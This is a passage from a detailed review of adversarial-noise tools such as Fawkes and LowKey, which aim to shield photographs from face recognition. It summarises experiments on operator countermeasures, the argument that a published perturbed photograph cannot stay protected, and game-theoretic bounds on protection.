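Shan and colleagues also tested ways an operator might remove or detect cloaks, assuming the operator knew exactly which recogniser the user had optimised against. Rotating, shifting and zooming the training pictures left protection at 100%. Blurring left it above 98% and cut the classifier's accuracy on other people by up to 18%. JPEG compression weakened the cloaks but harmed ordinary recognition more.

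A robust recogniser was a more serious threat. When the operator's network had 20 rounds of adversarial training and the user's surrogate had only three, protection fell to 64%. Raising the cloak's DSSIM above 0.01 restored protection to 100% but made the change to the photograph more visible.

Ton-That said Clearview could use cloaked pictures to get better at recognising altered images. Zhao answered that training on them would corrupt the recogniser, because the company could not know which photographs were cloaked. This objection applies only to scraped pictures, since Clearview would know which pictures it had cloaked itself.

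The researchers also found two ways an operator could detect cloaks and proposed a countermeasure to each. An operator who has photographs of the target person might notice that the user's embeddings are suspiciously close to the target's. Stopping the search early, with a fifth of the original distance still to go, hid this and kept protection at 100%. An operator with some clean photographs of the user might instead notice that the user's pictures form two clusters. Choosing a target at an average distance, rather than the greatest, made the gap between the clusters look normal and also kept protection at 100%.

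Shan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Users have to cloak most of the pictures of themselves that reach the web. Friends, employers and newspapers post some of these pictures, so the researchers advise users to remove name tags and to ask sites to delete old pictures where the law allows it. An operator determined to identify one person can follow that person home. A future technique might also defeat today's cloaks and expose photographs posted years earlier. The researchers write that they are "under no illusion" that Fawkes is future-proof, and call it a first step.

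### LowKey and nearest-neighbour search

Cherepanova and colleagues thought that Fawkes targeted the wrong kind of system. They argued that large operators use a pre-trained recogniser to find the nearest embeddings in a gallery, rather than training a classifier on each person's photographs. They also criticised the Fawkes test on commercial services for using a gallery of only 50 pictures and counting only the top match, when police often work from a list of suspects.

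LowKey has no target person. With x′ as the altered photograph and n surrogates, it solves

maximise (1/2n) · Σᵢ [‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²] / ‖fᵢ(A(x))‖ − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

A stands for face detection and alignment, which LowKey includes in the calculation so that the noise fits what the recogniser receives. G is a Gaussian blur. The first squared distance measures how far the altered photograph's embedding has moved, and the second measures this distance after blurring, so noise that a blur would erase scores lower. The blurred term also removes the need for a random start, because blurring the unaltered photograph already changes its embedding a little.

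The last term in LowKey's objective penalises visible change, with a weight α of 0.05. LowKey sets no fixed limit on that change, so some photographs change more than others. It takes 50 signed gradient steps against four surrogate models, one for each combination of two network designs and two training methods.

Cherepanova and colleagues' main test used a benchmark with more than 100,000 photographs of 530 known people, plus a million pictures of strangers. They protected every gallery picture of 100 randomly chosen known people, then searched with clean probes. The Azure test left out the strangers because Microsoft's service trains on the gallery and requires a name for everyone in it. The table gives the share of searches in which the operator found the right person, so lower numbers mean better protection.

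| Protection | Amazon, rank-1 | Amazon, rank-50 | Azure, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

At its strongest setting, Fawkes stopped Amazon's service from ranking the user first 22.5% of the time, but almost never kept the user out of the top fifty matches. That rate is closer to the 34% that Shan and colleagues got with an ordinary surrogate model than to the 100% they got with a robust one. The galleries are too different for a strict comparison, but the 22.5% comes from a test on 100 people and the other figures from a test on one, so it is a better guide to what a user could expect.

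Both the mixture of surrogates and the blur G proved necessary. Noise computed on a single network kept that network's success at finding the user in the top fifty to at most 0.9%, but some of the others still succeeded in about half of the searches. With all four surrogates, the rate was at most 5.5% on eight recognisers, although four of these were the surrogates themselves and the rest shared their training data. When the operator blurred pictures before recognition, rank-50 success was 65% to 79% against noise computed without G and below 10% against noise computed with it. Saving the protected pictures as JPEGs raised Amazon's rank-50 success only from 2.4% to 3.8%.

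LowKey did less well on large photographs, which are the kind phones take. In a smaller test with ten people, Amazon's service still found the right person in the top fifty in 32.5% of searches, and ranked them first in 11%. Each person had 17 gallery pictures on average. With only five, the top-fifty figure dropped to 11%, so Cherepanova and colleagues suggest changing profile pictures less often. This is nearly the opposite of Shan's advice to flood the web with cloaked pictures, but it makes more sense against a search engine, which needs only one photograph to match, whereas a classifier learns from all of a person's photographs together.

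The noise is also visible. Cherepanova and colleagues report that LowKey changes the texture of skin and adds spots, while Fawkes can add what look like moustaches or lines on the nose. When they raised α to 0.08 to make the pictures look better, Amazon's rank-50 success rate rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. They suspect that nobody can fool a good recogniser without a visible change, and they warn that systems built to be robust might overcome LowKey.

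### Uptake, and the update of 2021

The Chicago group released Fawkes in July 2020. By early August, people had downloaded it nearly 100,000 times, and BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) puts the total at more than 500,000 by April 2021 and over 840,000 by May 2022. Nobody knows how many of these people cloaked most of their pictures, as the method requires.

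In January 2021, Janssen and Carton repeated the Azure test with Fawkes version 0.3.1 (*An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, 2021). They took 101 photographs of one of themselves, cloaked 70 and trained Azure on those 70 together with photographs of 40 other people. Azure correctly identified the person in all 31 uncloaked photographs at every cloaking level. Its average confidence fell from 96.6% without cloaks to 79.3% at the highest level, so the cloaks had some effect but did not prevent a match.

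On 28 January, the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had changed Azure significantly. The team said its experiments seemed to show that Microsoft had trained the service against the released version of Fawkes. Wenger was less sure in the MIT Technology Review article that May, saying "We don't know what happened." Whatever the cause, Azure had become robust to cloaks that used to fool it. The change to Azure cannot explain the weak results that Cherepanova and colleagues got from Fawkes on Amazon's service.

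The team released Fawkes 1.0 in April 2021. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), it replaced the surrogate with newer ones trained with the ArcFace method, and chose among them at random to make the cloaks less predictable. Wenger said that it worked against Azure again, and called the contest a "cat-and-mouse arms race". The new version gave no added protection to photographs that people had already cloaked with the old version and posted.

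Zhao hoped that a platform like Facebook would cloak every picture its users uploaded, and a Facebook spokesman did not rule it out in 2020. Janssen and Carton built a small website to see what this would involve. On a laptop with a graphics card, cloaking one picture at the lowest setting took 90 seconds, about a third of it spent starting the program, and ten pictures took 160 seconds. They advised against using Fawkes on a large platform because of the cost and because Azure could already recognise faces despite the cloaking.

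### The tools in 2026

Fawkes was still free to download for Windows, Mac and Linux in early 2026. BGR dates its last update to May 2022, while Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records the last change to its code in August 2023. Fawkes has no phone version, so users have to move each picture to a computer before posting it. In November 2025, LowKey's page at the University of Maryland still described a web service that took about 30 seconds to process pictures, with a promise to delete them immediately afterwards. LowKey's users have to send their unprotected photographs to a server, whereas Fawkes runs entirely on the user's own machine.

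Journalists still recommend Fawkes, with reservations. Đuđić (2026), in *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition*, calls it "far from useless" and a deterrent rather than a guarantee. BGR says that Fawkes's effectiveness against current AI is unclear and suggests testing it by uploading the original and cloaked pictures to a chatbot and asking whether they show the same person. This is a poor test because a face search engine might still match the pictures even if the chatbot says they show different people, and the user has given another company an uncloaked photograph.

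Researchers are still building tools on the same premise and trying to make them easier to use. *Protego* (2025) computes one protective pattern for each user. Wang and colleagues say the software then bends that pattern into a 3D mask that fits the pose and expression in each new picture. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph of the user. It generates synthetic pictures of the same person and uses them to compute a perturbation that the user can add to any later photograph without further optimisation.

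## The case that a published photograph cannot stay protected

Fawkes, LowKey and their successors alter a photograph once, before it goes online. In 2021, Evani Radiya-Dixit, Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that such tools therefore cannot keep anyone safe for long, and they published the full paper in 2022 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They think even tools stronger than those of 2021 would have this problem, because the user has to choose the noise before the operator chooses the recogniser. They also think the tools can leave people worse off, since someone may post a picture they would otherwise have kept offline, wrongly believing that a cloak protects it.

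### A choice the user cannot take back

A user can delete or replace a posted picture, or install a better tool, but none of this changes a copy that an operator has already scraped. The operator can try new recognisers on that copy as they are published.

People can change a stolen password, but their faces stay much the same for years. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that a system with pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

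The perturbation therefore has to fool every recogniser the operator might use over those years, while the operator needs only one that it does not fool. Carlini (2022), in *A Last-Minute Keynote Talk for DLS*, reduced the problem to two logical quantifiers, whose order matters:

∀f ∃δ: for every recogniser f, some perturbation δ fools it

∃δ ∀f: some perturbation δ fools every recogniser f

Research on adversarial examples gives good grounds for believing the first statement. A published photograph needs the second, which is much stronger and does not follow from the first. (Every lock has a key, but that doesn't mean one key opens every lock.)

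The argument depends on the operator having the photograph itself. An operator who kept only embeddings could not convert them for a new recogniser and would have to download the picture again. That is a small obstacle if the picture is still online with the old noise in it.

### Two versions of the game

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues complain that earlier work never set out who moves when. They describe two games, the first of which has a single round:

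1. The user turns a set of photographs X, with names Y, into perturbed photographs X_adv.
2. The operator receives X_adv and Y and trains a recognition system f on them.
3. The operator applies f to a new, clean photograph x of the user.

The user wins if f misidentifies x and O(X, X_adv) = 1, meaning that a hypothetical judge O finds the perturbed photographs close enough to the originals. This static game leaves out that people keep posting photographs and operators keep scraping them.

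The dynamic game has many rounds. In each one, the user posts new photographs using whatever tool is then available, and the operator adds them to those from earlier rounds. Both can change their methods between rounds. The game resembles the "cat-and-mouse arms race" that Wenger described, except that the operator has a strategy the user cannot counter.

Suppose that in round 5 the operator finds a recogniser that resists the tools people used in rounds 1 to 3. The operator can then build the gallery from those rounds' photographs alone. If the user gets a better tool in round 6, it alters only photographs that the operator isn't using. Spam filtering is different, because a spammer whose messages are blocked can write new ones and lose nothing more from the old ones. The user's old photographs continue to identify the user, which is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that no arms race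 follows.

The strategy's drawback for the operator is that a gallery that stops at round 3 contains nobody who first appeared online in round 4, and its pictures of everyone else get older. A teenager who starts posting in round 4 with a new tool is safe until the operator finds a recogniser that resists that tool too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues allow for this, since their operator ignores newer pictures only until it finds a way to handle them.

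### How they tested it

The experiments used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. The researchers put 70% of each person's pictures in the gallery and kept the other 30% as clean probes. They chose one celebrity to represent the user, perturbed all of that person's gallery pictures at the tool's strongest setting, and left the other 529 celebrities' gallery pictures clean.

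The protection rate was the share of the user's probes for which the nearest gallery picture was labelled with the wrong name. The researchers repeated each test with each of 20 celebrities as the user and averaged the results. They tested three tools: the original Fawkes (version 0.3, July 2020), LowKey (January 2021) and the updated Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021).

### An operator who has the tool

The starting point was WebFace, the recogniser that Fawkes 0.3 used as its surrogate. It misidentified 8% of probes of unprotected people and 55% to 77% of probes of protected users, depending on the protection tool.

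Acting as the operator, the researchers then adapted WebFace. They ran clean pictures of 265 of the celebrities through the tools, without looking at how the tools worked. They used pictures of all 265 people for Fawkes 0.3, but of only 150 for LowKey and 50 for Fawkes 1.0. They added a final layer to WebFace with one output for each of the 265 people and trained the whole network for 500 short steps to give the clean and perturbed versions of a person's pictures the same name. Then they removed the final layer and used the rest as a recogniser. The users in the test were not among the 265.

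After this training, none of the tools worked. The error rate for protected users was no higher than for the average person. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a 2023 commentary on the ICLR blog, puts that rate at 5% to 8%. The same recogniser resisted all three tools on PubFig, another set of celebrity pictures, without further training. Users fared no better if the operator trained a classifier on the named people, as the Fawkes team had assumed, instead of searching for the nearest picture. Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey caused error rates of at least 93% when the operator trained only a final layer, but similar training on perturbed examples lowered them to about the ordinary rate.

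In the *Protego* paper, Wang and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on protected faces might weaken their tool, but object that it needs manual labelling, which they call impractical for a large search engine. In the FaceScrub experiment, however, the names came with a public dataset, and the training did not require anyone to label the scraped pictures of the user. The objection would be stronger if a tool's noise differed so much between people that training on 265 celebrities did not carry over to anyone else.

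### Why a fixed perturbation is easier to resist

Researchers have spent years trying to make neural networks robust to adversarial examples, with limited success, so it may seem odd that 500 training steps were enough here. The two tasks are different. Adversarial training looks for network parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where L is the recogniser's loss for the correct name y and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum is the worst perturbation within the budget, and it changes whenever θ changes. Each improvement to the network therefore calls for a new search for noise that defeats it.

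The operator's task is closer to

min_θ E[ L(f_θ(x), y) + L(f_θ(A(x)), y) ]

where A(x) is the picture that the tool returns for x. A(x) doesn't depend on θ, so the operator can compute all the perturbed pictures once and then train as usual. This is no harder in principle than adding darkened or rotated copies of each picture to the training data.

The resulting recogniser does not need to be robust in general. A user who obtained its parameters might well compute new noise that fooled it, but that would not protect photographs already in the gallery. Some of the training may happen by accident. People forget to perturb a picture, or a friend posts a clean one, so the web contains both clean and perturbed pictures of the same person. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a recogniser trained on these would learn to match them.

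### Detecting protected photographs

An operator who has the tool can also train a classifier to detect pictures altered by it. The researchers trained a small image classifier on clean and perturbed pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. For both LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes 1.0, 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were perturbed (precision), and it flagged 99.8% of the perturbed pictures (recall). For the weakest setting of Fawkes, recall was still 98.4%.

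A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures also caught 99.8% of LowKey pictures, but one trained on LowKey pictures caught only 43.9% of those made with the strongest Fawkes setting. An operator might therefore recognise the output of a tool they have never run, but cannot count on it.

The operator can use the detector to discard perturbed pictures and match probes against the clean ones that remain. A false alarm does little harm, because it only removes one clean picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that police might take an interest in people who use these tools. The detector is less reliable for finding those people than its test results suggest, because half the pictures in the test were perturbed. Its precision and recall of 99.8% mean that it flagged about 0.2% of the clean pictures. If one photograph in 10,000 on the web were perturbed, then in a million photographs the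 detector would flag about 100 perturbed ones and 2,000 clean ones, so most of the people it flagged would never have used a tool.

### An operator who waits

The researchers tested the perturbed pictures on seven recognisers trained without any knowledge of the tools. This was meant to imitate an operator who is unaware of the tools and only changes recogniser.

Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, its own surrogate. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its new surrogate, Celeb1M, and also worked against three older recognisers. It failed against MagFace, which was trained with a different loss function, even though the training photographs were the same as Celeb1M's. LowKey worked against all the conventional recognisers, including MagFace.

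LowKey failed only against a recogniser that the researchers made from CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match pictures with captions. Unmodified, CLIP correctly named 83% of clean FaceScrub probes, and LowKey raised its error rate only to 29%. Training CLIP further on two collections of faces brought its accuracy above 95%, but removed most of its resistance to the noise. The researchers then took a weighted average of the two networks' parameters:

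θ = 0.6 · θ_tuned + 0.4 · θ_CLIP

This version had an accuracy of 92%, and it still correctly named LowKey users in 84% of probes.

The LowKey result is weaker evidence about operators who merely wait than it first appears. An operator who had never heard of LowKey and wanted the most accurate recogniser would presumably have kept the fully trained version, which lost most of CLIP's resistance. The averaged version kept that resistance but was somewhat less accurate. CLIP also came out in the same month as LowKey, and MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, so an operator facing Fawkes 1.0 did not have to wait at all. That is bad for the tool, but it makes the experiment better evidence of how badly noise can transfer to an unfamiliar recogniser than of the effect of time.

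To test the effect of time, the researchers used classifiers of everyday objects, because many are available from different years. They computed perturbations with PGD and a budget of 16/255 against four networks that were current in 2015, then tested later networks on the perturbed images. The table shows how often some of these ranked the correct label first.

| Classifier | Year | Clean pictures | Perturbed pictures |
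|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The noise lost much of its effect over five years, although nobody had designed the later classifiers to resist it. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues overstate the decline when they call the noise "near-ineffective" against later models. It still cut the accuracy of the best one by 26 percentage points, and a 2019 network was about as easy to fool as one from 2017. The decline was uneven, and a user could not have used it to predict when a particular photograph would lose its protection.

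### Old cloaks and stray clean photographs

To test whether upgrading to Fawkes 1.0 would help people who had used the first version, the researchers perturbed half of each user's gallery pictures with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0. Version 1.0 had fooled the Celeb1M recogniser every time, but with the mixed gallery the recogniser's error rate was 6%. Version 0.3 had almost no effect on Celeb1M, so the operator could match a probe to one of the pictures perturbed with that version.

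The protection rate also fell sharply when the researchers perturbed all but one picture. Fawkes had tolerated unperturbed pictures better in its own team's tests, probably because those tests used a trained classifier instead of a nearest-neighbour search.

Most adults already have unperturbed pictures online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that an operator could build a gallery using only pictures posted before the first of these tools appeared, and they conclude that even a perfect perturbation would now come too late for most people. The Fawkes team proposed countering leaked pictures by posting decoys under another name. Tramèr told the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, that this would not help because an operator with access to Fawkes could train a recogniser that is immune to it. An operator who used only older pictures would also never collect the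 decoys.

For people who have been on the web for years, this is the strongest part of the case, because it doesn't depend on progress in face recognition. It is weakest for people who were children when the tools came out, because there may be few earlier pictures of them and their faces have changed far more than an adult's would have.

### Keeping accuracy with two recognisers

An operator might not want to give up accuracy for everyone to identify the few people who use a protection tool. The CLIP recogniser, for instance, was slightly less accurate than MagFace on clean pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues show two ways to avoid this loss by combining MagFace with a more resistant recogniser, either CLIP or the one they had trained on perturbed pictures.

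If a person checks the results, as a police officer might, the system can return the top match from each of the two recognisers. MagFace's top match was correct for 96.6% of clean probes, and counting its second match as well raised this only to 96.8%. Using the other recogniser's top match instead of MagFace's second worked much better, because the two recognisers made very different mistakes.

An automatic system can run MagFace first and use the resistant recogniser only when MagFace's best match has a low similarity score. The researchers set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of clean pictures needed both recognisers. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on clean pictures and still identified most protected users.

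The automatic version works because the tools tend to push a user's gallery pictures away from everybody's face. Fawkes aims for another person's face, but that person need not be in the gallery. A clean probe of the user then has no close match, so the system passes it to the resistant recogniser because of its low score. Users could try to prevent this by working together. If Alice perturbed her pictures to match Bob's clean face, a snapshot of Bob would closely match them, and MagFace would misidentify him as Alice with high confidence. The operator could respond by running the detector on the matching gallery picture and using the resistant recogniser instead if the picture was perturbed. To defeat this check, Alice and Bob would have had to anticipate the detector before they posted their pictures.

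### Which steps are logic and which are measurement

If the operator keeps the photograph and the face stays recognisable, the photograph stops protecting the user once the operator has a recogniser that resists its noise. No later tool can repair the stored copy. This follows from the two conditions and needs no experiment.

Whether such a recogniser will appear for every kind of noise is an empirical question. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that these systems "can never be private" and extend the claim to any poisoning strategy, but they tested only three releases from two research groups, all from 2020 and 2021. Their games do not rule out noise that exploits something all useful recognisers share. They do give good reason not to count on such noise, since the user would have to correctly predict a decade of research and would get no warning if the prediction was wrong.

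The researchers also list several limits of their experiments. The operator's job may have been easier than it would be in practice, because the pictures were curated and only one person at a time used a tool. Other choices favoured the user. The researchers counted only the top match, although a police force could check 50, and they used faces that were already aligned and of a fixed size, so the noise did not have to survive alignment and resizing by an unknown system.

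Gallery size probably matters more than any of these. FaceScrub has only 530 people, so a perturbed picture can lose much of its similarity to the user's face and still be the nearest match. A perturbation that fails on FaceScrub might therefore still hide someone from a large search engine. A larger gallery would not help a user who has a clean picture in it. It also would not help against the adapted recogniser, if that recogniser does give clean and perturbed pictures nearly the same embedding.

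The argument does not cover perturbed probes. Tramèr gave the Chicago Maroon the example of a traveller who can return every year to an airport with face recognition, each time wearing a better mask. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also exclude methods that remove or replace the face, because people could no longer recognise the user either.

### Replies and later evidence

Wenger and Shan accepted much of this when they spoke to the Chicago Maroon. They said a new recogniser would always be able to defeat their latest cloak, but that raising an operator's costs was still worthwhile. The ICLR commentary agrees that the tools give people a false sense of security. It also reports that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final conclusion, and its writers would like a temporary technical fix while legislation catches up. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see legislation as users' only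 hope.

Some later researchers have accepted this conclusion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call perturbations inherently unsustainable because developers keep retraining recognisers, and propose instead replacing the face with a synthetic one that people still find familiar. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), which uses an image generator to remove protective noise before training, concludes that perhaps no imperceptible perturbation can protect pictures.

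Others accept that the user perturbs a photograph only once, and try to make the noise last. *Unlearnable Faces* designs perturbations to survive whatever cropping and resizing an operator might choose later, and keeps the operator's accuracy below 10% in a test with 25 people. But it assumes that the operator has no existing recogniser and trains one from scratch, which removes the main advantage of moving second. *Protego* tests its noise on two recognisers that were not used to make it. The noise cut the share of correct search results from 98% to 34% on MagFace and from 82% to 20% on FaceNet, even when both the query and the database pictures were perturbed. These are good results against unfamiliar recognisers, but MagFace dates from 2021 and FaceNet from 2015, and both are older than one of the surrogates used to make the noise, a 2022 design, so the results are weak evidence that the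 noise would work against future recognisers.

In the most direct recent check, published in November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues scored existing protected pictures on three modern recognisers that had not been used to make the noise. A stored gallery faces the same test when its operator changes recogniser. The researchers counted the protection as successful when the perturbed picture scored below the match threshold against its own clean original, at a false accept rate of 1% and with normal face alignment. Ordinary momentum noise (MI-FGSM) with a budget of 16/255 succeeded in only 0.6%, 0.7% and 5.9% of cases on the three recognisers. Noise that concentrated a larger budget on the face and took alignment into account succeeded in 78.4%, 81.6% and 97.5%.

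The first set of results is what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues would predict. The second shows that changing the recogniser does not always undo the protection, so not every kind of noise has to fail as Fawkes 1.0 did against MagFace. But the stronger noise allowed changes of up to 26 levels out of 255, and none of the three recognisers had been trained on examples of it. Five hundred steps of such training were enough to defeat the tools of 2021, and an operator who has kept the pictures can try the same on them at any time.

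## The case for limited protection

Adding noise to a photograph may be worthwhile even if any operator who keeps the photograph will eventually have a recogniser that resists it. If the noise works for two years, searches fail during that time, which may be when the user most needs protection, perhaps from a stalker or while dating under a pseudonym. People who defend limited protection ask how many identifications a tool prevents, for how long, and what burden it places on each side.

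Fawkes's developers described its protection as limited from the start. In August 2020, Zhao told UChicago CS that the tool "evens the playing field just a little bit", and the department's article said it would make recognition without consent harder and more expensive. *AuraMask* (2026), which presents a toolkit for making protective photo filters, describes such defences as a form of resistance that complicates an operator's training or casts doubt on its matches.

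### An operator who works in bulk

Wenger and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on Fawkes, give the fullest account of what such tools can and cannot do. They assume the operator processes faces in bulk, and they expect current tools to fail if the operator instead targets one person, for example by hiring a private investigator.

A bulk operator cares about accuracy across the whole gallery. If one person in 10,000 uses a protection tool, missing all of them lowers the operator's overall success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, which may not be worth fixing. But the fix can take little computation. The 500 training steps that defeated Fawkes and LowKey had to be run only once and worked for all the users in the test. Extra work would deter an operator much more if it had to be repeated for every user, as it might with a tool that gave each user's noise its own secret randomness.

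The Walmart case partly fits the assumption. The video maker singled out one man, but the face-search site had presumably processed his photographs in bulk along with everyone else's. Noise that defeated the site's ordinary processing would have been enough to protect him, because someone making prank videos is unlikely to train a recogniser. The police are a harder case. Shan and colleagues expected Fawkes to have less effect on agencies with legal access to face images, because those agencies don't depend on what people post.

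### Five stages and five properties

Wenger and colleagues divide face recognition into five stages and sort 30 protection proposals by the stage they disrupt:

1. **Collection.** The operator scrapes photographs or takes them. People can cover their faces, and websites can limit scraping.
2. **Front end.** Software finds and crops the face. A patterned T-shirt can stop it from detecting the wearer.
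3. **Training.** The operator trains a recogniser, which altered training pictures can spoil.
4. **Gallery.** The operator stores embeddings of known people. Fawkes and LowKey work here.
5. **Matching.** The operator compares a probe with the gallery. Patterned glasses and perturbed probes work here.

They then rate each group on five properties. In the table, "yes" means that existing tools have the property, "promising" means that they could plausibly acquire it, and "unclear" means that efforts to add it would require significant progress and might fail.

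| Stage disrupted | Lasts as recognisers improve | Works despite clean photographs online | Needs no outside help | Little trouble for the user | Little risk to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | promising | unclear | unclear | promising | yes |
| Front end | promising | unclear | yes | promising | yes |
| Training | unclear | unclear | unclear | promising | unclear |
| Gallery | promising | promising | yes | promising | unclear |
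| Matching | unclear | yes | yes | promising | unclear |

No group was rated as offering lasting protection. The evidence for short-term protection was also limited, because researchers had tested only 12 of the 30 proposals on a real-world recognition system.

Two of the ratings for gallery tools look generous. Wenger and colleagues call lasting protection "promising" because a user could in theory corrupt every photograph of themselves that reaches the operator, although they say no existing tool does this consistently. Even if one did, the operator could try a new recogniser on the stored pictures. They also suggest that adding protected pictures can gradually disguise a person who already has unprotected ones online. That could work against a classifier that learns from all the pictures together, but a face search needs only one good match. Wenger and colleagues report that Clearview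 once identified someone from a single picture in which the person was a faint reflection in a mirror.

Every tool so far has inconvenienced its users with visible noise, odd clothing or extra computing. This matters more if the protection is only partial, since few people will accept blotchy skin in their photos for a modest reduction in risk. *AuraMask* therefore trains its filters to suit people's taste as well as to fool recognisers.

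The last column covers people who never chose to use a tool. If an operator mistakes the user for somebody else, the police may arrest that other person. Wenger and colleagues note that recognition systems already misidentify people of colour more often and that protection tools show similar biases. The benefits are uneven too. *Who Wore It Best And Who Paid Less* (2024) compared Fawkes's effects across demographic groups and found that African American men got the most protection, and that African Americans as a group got more protection than white people with less visible change.

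### What the survey concedes and proposes

Wenger and colleagues accept most of the case against lasting protection, including that an operator can attack a stored photograph repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. The noise may be much less effective than expected if the user has misjudged the recogniser. Wenger and colleagues add that operators can train recognisers to resist the noise or try to remove it. Developers of protection tools usually cannot examine commercial systems or find out whether companies have adapted to their tools. Wenger and colleagues therefore disagree with Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly about whether temporary protection is worth having.

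One proposal in Wenger and colleagues' survey is to build provable guarantees into the method that computes the noise. They don't explain how, and it would be difficult. A proof about one known recogniser doesn't establish anything about an unknown one, so a useful proof would have to cover a whole class of recognisers, including future ones. The user's friends can still recognise the face in the photograph, so enough information remains to identify it. A proof would have to rule out any software that uses that information as well as people do. The survey's alternatives avoid subtle noise, for example by preventing collection or interfering with cameras.

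Wenger and colleagues also want online platforms to run the protection. A platform can perturb the pictures that a user's friends post, as well as the user's own. It can also coordinate decoys across many accounts, slow down scrapers and trace stolen pictures. This would mainly improve coverage. It would not keep the noise effective for longer, because a scraped copy can't be updated, whoever perturbed it. It would also weaken the argument that operators won't bother to defeat protection used by a small minority. If a large platform perturbed every upload, operators would have a strong reason to defeat its method and many examples to study. The platform would also see the unprotected originals, a loss of privacy acknowledged in the survey.

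### Choosing noise without knowing the countermeasure

The survey does not calculate how much protection remains when an operator uses countermeasures. *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017) had already shown how to calculate this under strict assumptions. In its game, the user perturbs a probe and the operator applies a countermeasure to it, such as blurring, before running the recogniser. Each side knows the other's options but not which one the other will choose. Both know the recogniser, which does not change.

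Let pᵢⱼ be the recognition rate when the user chooses noise i and the operator chooses countermeasure j. The operator wants this rate to be high and the user wants it to be low. Either side can use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among the options at random with set probabilities. If θᵢ is the probability of choosing noise i, the user looks for the probabilities that solve

min_θ maxⱼ Σᵢ θᵢ pᵢⱼ

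The sum is the average recognition rate against countermeasure j, and the maximum is the rate the operator gets with the best countermeasure. The solution limits the average recognition rate to an upper bound, whichever countermeasure on the list the operator chooses. John von Neumann's 1928 theorem implies that the operator has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least a rate equal to this bound, so neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

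Here is a small game with invented recognition rates:

| | Countermeasure 1 | Countermeasure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 10% | 60% |
| Noise B | 50% | 20% |

A user who always chooses A risks a rate of 60%, and one who always chooses B risks 50%. If the user chooses A with probability p, the average rates in per cent are

countermeasure 1: 10p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 40p

countermeasure 2: 60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p

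Raising p lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the worst case is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at p = 3/8, where both are 35%. The operator can also guarantee 35% by using each countermeasure half the time. If the user learned that the operator always used countermeasure 1, they could switch to A and cut the rate to 10%.

### The bound in an experiment

Oh and colleagues tested this on 4,820 head pictures of 366 people, cropped from Flickr photographs. Their recogniser was an image network whose final layer they had trained on about ten other pictures of each person. It correctly identified 87.8% of the unperturbed pictures.

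The noise was computed on the same network that was tested, so the experiment does not test transfer. The plain noise reduced recognition to zero, but resizing the image and rounding its colour values to whole numbers, as saving it requires, raised the rate to 4%. The operator could also shift, blur or crop the image, or add random noise, or could run the network on the original and all four processed versions and average the scores.

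The user could choose the plain noise or one of five versions computed to survive particular countermeasures. The table gives the recognition rates, in per cent, for the plain noise and the two most useful versions.

| Noise computed to survive | Saving only | Shift | Random noise | Blur | Crop | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4.0 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 9.9 |
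| Blur | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| All four countermeasures | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

A user who always applies the same type of noise does best with the noise made for blur, which keeps recognition to 8.6% or less. Randomly alternating between that noise (61% of the time) and the version made for all four countermeasures (39%) lowers the bound to 7.3%. The same calculation on three other networks gave bounds between 4.9% and 8.5%. Preparing for the countermeasures cut the worst case from 22.2% to 8.6%, while randomising cut it by only another 1.3 percentage points.

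Countering the perturbations also lowers the operator's accuracy on everyone else's pictures. The operator's best mixed strategy is to add random noise 52% of the time and blur 48% of the time. On unperturbed pictures, random noise lowered the recognition rate from 87.8% to 64.0% and blur lowered it to 81.2%, so this strategy would identify only about 72% of them. This loss is not part of the game, which counts only perturbed pictures. A bulk operator could not ignore it, though one able to process every picture in several ways would avoid most of it.

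In a side result, Oh and colleagues computed noise that cut one network's recognition rate from 87.8% to 8.7% while raising another's from 83.8% to 97.9%. A platform could in principle use such noise to block recognition by outsiders while still using its own face recognition to suggest tags to users, but it would need access to the outsiders' network or a good surrogate for it.

### What the bound leaves out

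The bound covers only the listed countermeasures. Oh and colleagues show that a user who doesn't know the operator can add random noise always chooses the noise made for blur and expects a rate of at most 5.8%. But the operator adds random noise and gets 8.6%.

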